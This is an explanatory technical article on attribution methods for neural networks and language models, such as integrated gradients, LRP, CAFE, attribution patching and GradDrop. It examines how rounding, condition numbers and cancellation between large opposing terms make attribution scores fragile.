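# Conditioning and numerical fragility as a reliability test for model explanations

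## What are attributions, rounding errors and condition numbers?

An attribution is a set of scores that explains one output of a machine-learning model by showing how much each input feature or internal component contributed to it. Features are usually pixels for an image classifier and words or word pieces for a language model. Components are parts of the model, such as neurons, layer outputs or attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the pixels of retinal scans so that specialists could see which parts of the eye influenced a predicted grade of diabetic retinopathy. Researchers who reverse-engineer language models use component scores as evidence about which parts carry out a given task.

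Attribution scores are computed with only a few digits of precision, and often with approximations as well. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies such calculations, measures a problem's sensitivity to small errors by its condition number, the largest factor by which a small relative change in the data can grow in the exact answer. If the condition number is large, a score may reflect small errors more than the model. Whether large condition numbers identify bad explanations in practice is an empirical question.

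### Scores for input features

Write f(x) for the model's output, a single number such as the score of one label, on an input with features x₁ to x_d. The cheapest attribution, gradient times input, multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the feature's value. For a network, it can miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

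Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input. The baseline, such as a black image, represents the absence of features.

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Five points give a score of 0.8 in this example, and 300 give 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

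Shapley values come from game theory. The features join one at a time, in every possible order, and each one scores the average change in output at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all d! orderings

Here P is the set of features that joined before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, with baseline values or averages replacing the rest. The exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, so most programs sample orderings at random.

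Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, which means that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For integrated gradients, this follows from the chain rule. The slopes, each weighted by how far its feature travels, sum to the rate at which f changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. For Shapley values, the changes within each ordering sum to the total, so their averages do too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. Because of completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also provides a check that takes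 little compute. If the scores don't sum to the known total, the integral needs more points.

Gradient times input lacks completeness in general. (Sarpong and Commey grant it only to linear models, which is a little too strict. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and that is enough to make the scores sum to f(x).)

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature a half. Changing the baseline can also change the scores. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients yields (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). None of these scores is an error, because each combination of method and baseline defines a different quantity. Individual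 scores can also be far larger in magnitude than their total, as long as they have opposite signs.

### Scores for internal components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that component methods reuse the techniques of feature methods: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The simplest component method for language models exploits a step that is already linear. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, adds the outputs of its heads and layers into one running vector. At the end it turns that vector into a logit, a raw score, for each candidate word. As *For What Reason?* (2026) sets out, the difference between two words' logits is then the dot product of the final vector with a fixed direction w. Since the final vector is a sum, each component's contribution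 h_c has its own dot product, and direct logit attribution uses that as the score:

score(c) = w · h_c

These scores add up to the logit difference if one includes the initial word vectors and any bias terms, and holds the scale factor in the final normalisation step fixed. Each score measures only a component's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effect through later layers.

Activation patching catches the indirect effects too, because it intervenes on the model. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual procedure:

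1. Run the model on a clean prompt, say "The capital of France is", and store the activation (the numbers that the component puts out).
2. Take a corrupted prompt that differs in one key fact, say "The capital of Italy is".
3. Run the corrupted prompt with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and measure how far the output moves back towards "Paris".

If a is the activation on the corrupted prompt, a + δ the one on the clean prompt, and M the output measure, typically a logit difference, the score is

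Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Researchers treat this as the reference measurement, but it takes a separate run for every component, and even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 attention heads. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Its estimate has an error wherever M is curved. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write that error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the activation changes.

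How much this matters seems to vary a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared activation patching with attribution patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any perturbation type, but activation patching found a negative effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found attribution patching no more accurate on a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout a transformer and would be an obvious possible cause of such failures.

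Patching scores are not complete in general, even when each is exact. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, and both go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 0, but patching both raises it to 1.

### Floating-point numbers

A computer stores most real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, a string of significant digits and an exponent. The number of significant bits determines how closely spaced the values are. The 32-bit format fp32 has 24 significant bits, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, a relative step of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The 16-bit format bf16, which Google proposed for neural networks, has 8, so its relative step is 2⁻⁷, or about 7.8 × 10⁻³. Rounding to the nearest value introduces a relative error of at most half a step, and tables often list this bound, called the unit roundoff. Nicholas Higham's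 *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) gives it as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ for fp32 and 3.91 × 10⁻³ for bf16.

The fp32 format carries about eight decimal digits and bf16 about three. For example, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive bf16 numbers (Higham, *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*, 2020). The two formats have about the same range because their exponents have the same number of bits.

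Because bf16 keeps so few digits, the order of additions can change the result. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and the next bf16 number, 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. So (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. The same thing happens in fp32 at 16,777,216 + 1. This matters for neural networks because graphics processors split long sums among parallel workers, and the split can change with the software or the number of inputs in a batch. Hardware designers reduce the problem by multiplying in bf16 and adding in fp32, as in an Intel specification that Higham describes.

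### Condition numbers

How much harm does a small error do? Change x by a small relative amount ε, from x to x + εx. The output moves by about f′(x) · εx. Divide by f(x) to make that a relative change, divide by ε, and the result is the relative condition number:

κ(x) = |x f′(x) / f(x)|

The absolute condition number is |f′(x)|, the change in output per unit of change in input. It can be small when the relative condition number is large. For the natural logarithm at x = 1.01, the absolute condition number is 0.99, but the relative one is 1/|log x|, about 100. Raising x by 0.1% moves the logarithm from 0.00995 to 0.01095, a rise of 10%. The absolute change is only 0.001, but the output is so close to zero that this is a large fraction of it. By contrast, f(x) = 1/x has a relative condition number of 1 everywhere. In an example from the lecture notes *Error propagation*, an error of 2% in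 x = 2 leads to an error of 2.04% in the result.

With many inputs, the vector of inputs replaces x, the matrix of all first derivatives replaces f′, and norms (measures of overall size) replace absolute values. Sums and gradients have their own condition numbers. As Higham stresses in *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), a condition number depends on the problem, the data, the norm and whether changes are measured in relative or absolute terms, so an explanation's condition number means little until all four are specified. It also describes the worst case. Small changes to an ill-conditioned problem can change the answer a lot, but many of them won't. Higham adds that for several classic problems, including matrix inversion, the condition number of the condition number is roughly the condition number itself. This complicates its use as a test, because it is hardest to compute accurately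 when it is large.

A bad answer can also come from a bad method. A problem is ill-conditioned if its exact answer is sensitive to the data, and no method of calculation can remove that sensitivity. An algorithm is unstable if it adds large errors beyond those due to the problem's conditioning. The textbook chapter *Stability* uses the equation x² − (10⁶ + 10⁻⁶)x + 1 = 0, whose roots are 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶. The roots are far apart, and small relative changes in the coefficients barely affect them, so the problem is well-conditioned. But the quadratic formula finds the smaller root by subtracting two numbers close to a million. In fp32 they round to the same number, and the formula returns exactly 0. The product of the roots is 1, so dividing 1 by the larger root gives the smaller one to full precision.

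To tell an unstable calculation from an ill-conditioned one, numerical analysts ask which data would have made the computed answer exactly right. The backward error is the relative distance from the true data to those data. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) calls an algorithm backward stable if its backward error is always at most a modest multiple of the unit roundoff. The error in the answer is then at most about the condition number times the backward error. An unstable attribution calculation should be rewritten, whereas an ill-conditioned one requires either more accurate data or less reliance on the score.

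### Why a score can move

Suppose that someone computes an attribution twice, with the same method and baseline but with some change of precision, settings or input, and the scores differ. There are four possible reasons:

- Rounding: the arithmetic kept too few digits, or added the same terms in a different order.
- Approximation: the method replaced the quantity it was meant to compute with a simpler one, as when integrated gradients uses five points or attribution patching ignores curvature.
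- Sampling: the method averaged over random draws, as Shapley estimates do, and drew different ones. The error falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many.
- A real change in the model's computation: the input, the weights or the precision of the model itself changed, the model now works out its output differently, and a correct score ought to move.

Several of these errors can occur at once, and reducing one can increase another. For example, using more points along the path of integrated gradients reduces the approximation error, but each point adds another term to round. Lowering the precision of the whole model causes a different problem, because it both rounds the attribution and changes the computation that the attribution is supposed to explain.

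## How does cancellation make an attribution fragile?

Some attribution scores are sums of many terms, and others are fractions of a sum. If the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total is much smaller than the individual terms, so an error that is small relative to each term can be larger than the total.

### The condition number of a sum

Let S = t₁ + … + tₙ be a sum that is not zero, and change every term by a relative amount of at most ε. Each tᵢ moves by at most ε|tᵢ|, so S moves by at most ε Σ|tᵢ|. Dividing by |S| gives a relative change of at most εκ, where

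κ = Σ|tᵢ| / |Σtᵢ|

This κ is the cancellation factor. No smaller factor would be enough, because if every positive term grows by the fraction ε and every negative term shrinks in magnitude by the same fraction, S changes by exactly the fraction εκ. The cancellation factor is therefore the condition number of the sum for relative changes in the individual terms. It is 1 if all the terms have the same sign, and it has no upper limit. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) gives the same formula.

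Take 1000.3 − 999.8 = 0.5. The cancellation factor is 2000.1/0.5, or about 4,000. Near 1,000, consecutive bf16 numbers are 4 apart, so both terms round to 1000 and the answer is 0. Neither term changed by more than 0.03%, but the total is gone. In fp32 the spacing is about 0.00006. The unit roundoff of 6 × 10⁻⁸ times 4,000 gives a worst-case error of 0.024%, so the answer survives. (It comes out as exactly 0.5, because both terms happen to round down by the same amount.)

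The subtraction adds no error here, because floating-point subtraction is exact when the two numbers have the same sign and are within a factor of two of each other. Rounding the terms to bf16 had already removed the digits in which they differed. Storing the terms in bf16 and adding them in fp32 would therefore also give 0.

Long sums accumulate further error because each partial sum is rounded too. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) writes the computed result as the sum of the original terms, each multiplied by a factor 1 + δ for every addition it goes through. For n terms, the worst-case relative error is then roughly n times the unit roundoff times κ. With 1,000 terms and a cancellation factor of 4,000, that is 24% even in fp32. Rounding errors with random signs mostly offset one another, though, so a typical error would be below 1%.

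One remedy is to use more digits where they are needed. *QRecoupling.jl* (2026) describes software for a problem in quantum physics that involves sums with severe cancellation. The program repeats any sum that it rejects in more accurate arithmetic, and its largest relative error in tests was 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. This works because the program can recompute every term to any precision, but the terms of an attribution come from a network that runs at some fixed precision. Adding them with more digits can't restore the digits that the network's arithmetic has dropped.

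The separate terms can still be accurate. In bf16, 1000.3 is stored with an error of 0.03%, which is small enough for almost any purpose. The order of the terms is also preserved as long as the gaps between them are larger than their errors, so a ranking of features can be reliable even when the total of their scores is not. But a term's share of the total, tᵢ/S, inherits the error in S, so a statement like "bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction" is only as accurate as the total.

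A single feature's score is usually itself a sum, so cancellation can happen within a feature as well as between features. If it happened only between features, one could keep the ranking and discard the percentages.

### Gradients as sums over paths

An input feature can affect a network's output by many routes. Call a path any route from the feature to the output that goes through one neuron in each layer. As Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the chain rule makes the gradient a sum over all of these paths:

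∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights) · (product of the slopes f′(z))

Here z is a neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs, and f is its activation function. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so a ReLU network's gradient is the sum of the weight products over the paths whose neurons are all active.

Suppose that x reaches y through two active neurons. One path has weights 20 and 5, whose product is 100, and the other has weights 11 and −9, whose product is −99. The gradient is the sum of these products, 1, and the cancellation factor is 199. If x = 1, gradient times input gives x a score of 1, which doesn't show that two large terms nearly cancelled. Raising the weight of 20 by 1% doubles the score.

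(That doubling reflects a real change in the model, but the cancellation factor also bounds the error from rounding the intermediate products.)

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) models a network with random weights, as at the start of training, and finds that the path products average zero and are uncorrelated. The sum over P active paths is therefore typically about √P times the size of one product, while the sum of the absolute values grows in proportion to P. So the cancellation factor grows roughly as √P, with a constant that depends on the depth and on how the weights vary. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a starting point for estimating cancellation in a trained network.

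We can find the factor without listing the paths. A backward pass that uses the absolute values of all weights and slopes sums the absolute values of all the path products, and it takes about as much compute as the gradient. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) uses a similar method to find the strongest path of each sign. It stores the most positive and most negative path from each node to the output, and swaps the two whenever it crosses an edge with a negative derivative.

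The result is an upper bound on fragility, and probably a loose one. Many paths share each weight, so changing a weight changes them all at once, and these changes often offset each other. The cancellation factor also depends on how finely the score is divided. Splitting a term leaves the total unchanged, but it can raise the sum of absolute values and never lowers it. A cancellation factor therefore means little unless the terms are defined.

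*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that trained networks contain such cancellation. It applies the path decomposition to integrated gradients. Each path's contribution is its product of derivatives, integrated along the line from the baseline to the input. The contributions of all paths that start at one pixel sum to that pixel's integrated gradient, and the contributions of all paths sum to the total change in output.

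Liu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and picked out a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and generally important. On images of a 3, it was active but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because its 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to that score were strong but cancelled. Their positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for scores on which the neuron had a large net effect, such as "8" and "9". Grouping the paths by the later neurons they pass through hid most of the cancellation, because those neurons' net effects on a given score mostly had the same sign.

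This experiment shows cancellation but not fragility, because nobody perturbed the network to see how far the neuron's score would move. Cancellation is not a defect in the network, either. In a model of the mouse retina, Liu and colleagues found that inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that the inhibition shapes the cell's response. Parts of a language model can offset one another similarly. In such cases, the near-zero score is correct but summarizes poorly what the neuron does.

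### Rules that divide by a sum

Two families of methods seem to be in much worse trouble, because they divide by sums that can be close to zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output, calls that amount "relevance", and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each neuron hands its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If zᵢⱼ is input i's value times its weight into neuron j, the basic rule is

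Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance. Sarpong and Commey describe this rule as numerically unstable near zero. For example, if a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, they sum to 0.1, so the shares are 50 and −49. If the 5 rises by 1%, to 5.05, the sum becomes 0.15 and the shares become about 34 and −33. If the 5 drops by 1% instead, the first share jumps to 99. If it drops by 3%, the sum is negative and the first share is −97.

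DeepLIFT works with changes from a baseline input. It hands back the difference between the model's two outputs, and its "Rescale" rule divides each input's change in contribution by the total change in the neuron's weighted sum:

share of i = (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ) / (Σz − Σz̄)

where the bars mark values at the baseline. Here the denominator is small whenever the neuron's weighted sum is nearly the same for the input and the baseline, however much the separate contributions have changed. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the rule matches integrated gradients within a single layer.

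The standard fix for LRP is the ε-rule, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares in the example are 5/0.2 = 25 and −4.9/0.2 = −24.5. After the 1% rise they are 20.2 and −19.6, so the first share drops by 19% instead of 33%. However, the shares before the rise add up to only 0.5, so half of the neuron's relevance is lost. If the contributions were 5 and +4.9, the same constant would remove only 1%. Most of the loss falls on neurons with weak or contradictory inputs, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) points out.

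The constant needs the same sign as the sum. If the contributions were 4.9 and −5, adding +0.1 would make the denominator exactly zero.

Other rules preserve the total but have other drawbacks. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) considers dividing each term's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values. This sum is small only when all the terms are small, but the method loses the signs. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It distributes α times the relevance among the positive ones and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. *ECQx* (2021) uses β = 1 in convolutional layers, because with β = 0, parts of the network that contributed only negatively can end up with zero relevance. The table applies each rule to the same neuron.

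| Rule | Shares for 5 and −4.9 | Shares for 5.05 and −4.9 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50, −49 | 33.7, −32.7 | 1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 25, −24.5 | 20.2, −19.6 | 0.5, then 0.6 |
| Absolute values | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.508, 0.492 | 1 |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1 |

The last row is less ideal than it looks, because its shares would still be 2 and −1 if the negative contribution were −0.01. With one input in each pool, the shares don't depend on the relative sizes of the contributions. The rule can also fail when a pool is empty or nearly so. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found it "quite unstable" with many zeros among the inputs or weights, and went back to a version of the ε-rule.

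### Where the small denominators cancel out

The example is flawed because it held the neuron's relevance fixed while the neuron's input changed. In a ReLU network, the relevance would change too.

A neuron's relevance is proportional to its own output, because the layer above distributes relevance according to what each neuron contributed. For an active ReLU neuron, the output is the weighted sum, which the rule then divides by. In the example, the neuron outputs 0.1. If the model's output rises one for one with this neuron's, its relevance is also 0.1, and its inputs receive 0.1 × 50 = 5 and 0.1 × (−49) = −4.9. After the 1% rise in the first contribution, the neuron's relevance is 0.15 and the inputs receive 5.05 and −4.9, so the first input's score also rises by 1%.

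Ancona and colleagues prove this in general. LRP with a negligible ε is the same as gradient times input, except that it replaces each activation function's slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so all the small denominators cancel and the method reduces to gradient times input.

The stabilising constant therefore makes the first input's score less stable in the ReLU example. With ε = 0.1, the score rises by 21%, from 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 to 20.2 × 0.15 = 3.03, compared with 1% under the basic rule. The constant does make the score shrink gradually as the weighted sum approaches zero, whereas under the basic rule it drops from 5 to 0 when the neuron switches off. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which uses ε = 0.1 in a ReLU network, reports a smoother redistribution of relevance for this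 reason. However, ReLU networks don't need the constant to protect against division by a small number, and adding it loses some relevance.

The denominators do matter elsewhere:

- **Activation functions that aren't zero at zero.** A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus activations. The scores piled up on a few pixels, and they suspect that these ratios were the cause.
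- **Rules that leave out the bias.** A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. The proof needs it in the denominator, where it takes a share of the relevance. Give the example neuron a bias of 0.9, so that it outputs 1.0, and divide by the inputs' contributions alone. The relevance is now 1, the scores are 50 and −49, and the 1% rise cuts the first one to about 35.
- **Multiplication inside the network.** LSTMs, an older kind of language network, multiply signals together, and LRP needs extra rules for that. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) needed no constant on a toy task. On a sentiment task, the same study used ε = 0.001 for most versions of LRP, but one version needed 0.2 before it was numerically stable.

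Very deep models can also show numerical inconsistencies with or without the constant, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

DeepLIFT is less fragile than LRP because its version of the ratio, (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), is the average slope between the baseline and the input, which can't exceed the function's steepest slope (0.25 for a sigmoid). When z and z̄ nearly coincide, a program may still lose digits by dividing one tiny difference by another. The algorithm is then unstable, but the quantity is well-conditioned, and using the slope at z instead avoids the loss. DeepLIFT still has a problem with multiplication. Ancona and colleagues show that it loses completeness for the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises by 1, but each input gets a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2.

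Division by a small sum is therefore less dangerous than it first appears, at least for ReLU networks with the bias included. But the large opposing terms remain. The inputs in the example score 5 and −4.9, so any score that adds them, such as one for a group of pixels or for a feature that reaches the neuron through both inputs, has a cancellation factor of 99.

### Conflicting features and separate scores

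One response is to stop adding the positive and negative effects together. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, starting from a definition of conflict between two sets of features, C and C′. Removing a set means giving its features their baseline values. C counteracts C′ if adding C to C′ moves the output in the opposite direction from adding C′ alone. The size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two movements.

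Their first example is a neuron that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain, x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, and the output for the risk of a heart attack. With both symptoms present, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. Without x₂ the output would be 0.9, and without either symptom it would be 0. So x₂ cancels the 0.9 that x₁ would otherwise add. But the neuron's slope is zero when the weighted sum is negative, so gradient-based methods give both symptoms a score of 0, as if neither affected the output.

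These scores can change abruptly. In a similar neuron, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ = 1, moving x₂ from −1.01 to −0.99 raises the output only from 0 to 0.01 but changes gradient times input from (0, 0) to (1, −0.99).

Dejl and colleagues estimate that such conflicts involve 49% of neurons in their ordinary networks for tabular data and 30% in their transformers. These figures are rough because they are counts of inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, not direct counts of conflicts. A ReLU neuron that receives only negative contributions is counted even though it has no conflict, while an active neuron with a conflict is left out.

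An XNOR network outputs 1 if its two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, by computing 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both neurons receive exactly 0, and gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all score both features 0. These scores satisfy completeness because the output is also 1 at the baseline. Yet changing either input alone would change the output to 0.

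The other network is a single neuron, GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂), where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. From the baseline (1, 1) to the input (2, 2), the neuron's weighted sum goes from −1 to −2 and its output rises by only 0.11, from −0.16 to −0.05. Integrated gradients scores the features −5.66 and 5.77. These scores correctly sum to 0.11, but their cancellation factor is 101. Dejl and colleagues call this "attribution score explosion" because raising x₂ could never lift the output more than 0.16 above its baseline value.

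"Explosion" is a fair description of the scores' size, but they are the exact integrated gradients. They are also very fragile: if the weight of 50 rises by 1%, to 50.5, integrated gradients gives 0.44 and −0.45, with both signs reversed. This fragility comes from the method as much as from the network, since Shapley values for the same two networks barely change. The Shapley value of x₁ goes from 24.56 to about 25.0, because Shapley values also include the effect of changing x₁ alone, which is about 49 in the first network and 50 in the second.

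Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), the method that Dejl and colleagues propose, gives every feature one positive and one negative score. It carries two non-negative totals through the network:

1. At the input, a feature's rise above the baseline counts as positive and a fall as negative.
2. At a linear layer, positive totals that meet positive weights, and negative totals that meet negative weights, go into the positive total of the next neuron. The rest goes into its negative total. Biases get scores of their own.
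3. At an activation function, CAFE compares the function's values at the baseline, with the positive effects alone, with the negative effects alone, and with both. A constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much credit goes to effects that were cancelled.
4. A backward pass divides the final totals among the features and biases.

CAFE is numerically appealing because step 2 never subtracts one total from the other, and a sum of non-negative numbers has a cancellation factor of 1. Step 3 also limits the scores to changes that the activation function could produce. In the GELU network, a straight-line estimate would credit x₂ with raising the output by about 5.6, but CAFE caps this at 0.16.

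With c = 1, CAFE gives each XNOR input scores of +1 and −1, and the bias a score of +1. For the GELU network, it gives x₁ scores of +49.16 and −0.05, and x₂ scores of +0.16 and −49.16. Raising the weight to 50.5 increases the large positive score by about 2%, to 50.15. The positive and negative scores still sum to the change in output, so completeness holds. A reader can combine them into a single total, but that total is still fragile.

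CAFE also reports a conflict score, the smaller of the total positive and total negative feature scores. This is close to the cancellation factor. If the two totals are P and N, then

κ = 1 + 2 · min(P, N) / |P − N|

The conflict score is min(P, N) from the numerator, in units of the output, while κ compares it with what is left after cancellation. Dejl and colleagues tested the conflict score as a sign of unusual data. The score rose when two features that had agreed in training began to disagree, and fell when a feature was missing. These tests don't show whether the score identifies untrustworthy explanations.

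In *CAFE*, an earlier version of the same work, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) tested the remedy on data they had built so that certain binary features switched off the effect of others. This told them what the scores should be. In the smallest ReLU networks, the typical error was 3.18 for integrated gradients, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 0.35 for CAFE with c = 1. However, the expected scores are based on how the data were built, and a network might fit the data in another way. Dejl and colleagues suggest this is one reason c = 0.75 did better than c = 1 in the larger GELU networks.

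On real tabular data the gains were much smaller, as measured by infidelity, the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when the inputs change. Dejl and colleagues report that in ordinary networks, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed on all seven datasets. The largest improvement over the best of those methods was 17%, on a set of home-loan applications, but on most of the other datasets the improvement was a few per cent or nothing. In transformers, CAFE with c = 0.5 beat methods of similar speed on five of seven datasets. If hidden conflicts were a major cause of bad explanations in these models, one would expect a method designed to expose them to help more.

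CAFE can also be wrong, because it analyzes one neuron at a time. The function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always 0, but at x = 1 CAFE gives x a score of +1 and the bias a score of −1. CAFE also misses some conflicts. If a GELU neuron receives −2 and −5, its output is almost 0 and CAFE scores both inputs 0, though removing the −5 would change the output to −0.05.

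## Does cancellation hide important parts of a language model?

An attention head in a language model affects the output directly, through what it adds to the running vector, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. If the indirect effect mostly offsets the direct one, the total effect is a small difference between two large numbers, and a rough estimate of it can miss the head altogether.

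### Components that attribution patching misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, documented this failure in attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would find. The 2022 language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 word pieces, far too many to patch one by one, so they rank all the components by attribution patching and then patch only the highest-ranked ones. An overestimate wastes one run, but a severely underestimated component is never patched, so its effect is never properly measured.

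They patch in the opposite direction from the France and Italy example: they run the clean prompt and insert a component's activation from the corrupted one. The effect is the sum of its direct and indirect parts:

I = I_direct + I_indirect

Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1 and the cancellation factor is 19. The direct route is close to linear, so the gradient estimates it accurately. The indirect route goes through curved functions, and the gradient overstates it by 10%, giving −9.9 and an estimated total of 0.1. Overstating it by 11% would give 0.01, while understating it by 10% would give 1.9. An error of about this size can therefore shrink the score almost without limit but can only about double it, which is why cancellation is more of a problem for misses than for false alarms. Higher numerical precision wouldn't help, because the error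 comes from replacing a curve with a straight line.

GradDrop, the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Pick a layer and do the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. Every route through the layer drops out of the estimate, and all other routes stay.
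3. Repeat this for each of the L layers, so that every component has L estimates.
4. Average their absolute values and multiply by L/(L − 1). The correction is needed because blocking a component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect goes through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. The absolute values sum to 10.8, so the score is 10.8/9 = 1.2 instead of 0.1. This is close to the true effect only by luck, since the same component in a 40-layer model would score (10 + 3.8)/39, or 0.35. GradDrop therefore improves the ranking but doesn't measure the effect. It takes L backward passes instead of one, although reusing intermediate results cuts that roughly in half.

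To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues computed the direct effect ratio, which is the size of the direct effect divided by the size of the total effect, for neurons in the open model Pythia-12B. They used one pair of prompts, which asked for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. The three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

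A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is either 11.2 or 13.2 times the total, depending on the signs, so an error of 8 or 9% in the indirect effect can bring the estimate to zero. With a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be 16 or 23%. These two neurons fit the explanation well, but the neuron with a ratio of 0 doesn't, because it has no direct effect to cancel. (Neurons at earlier positions in the text can reach the output only through later attention heads.) Perhaps two of its indirect routes cancelled each other, which GradDrop would also disrupt, but the paper doesn't test this. So the direct evidence for the mechanism comes from two neurons on one pair of prompts.

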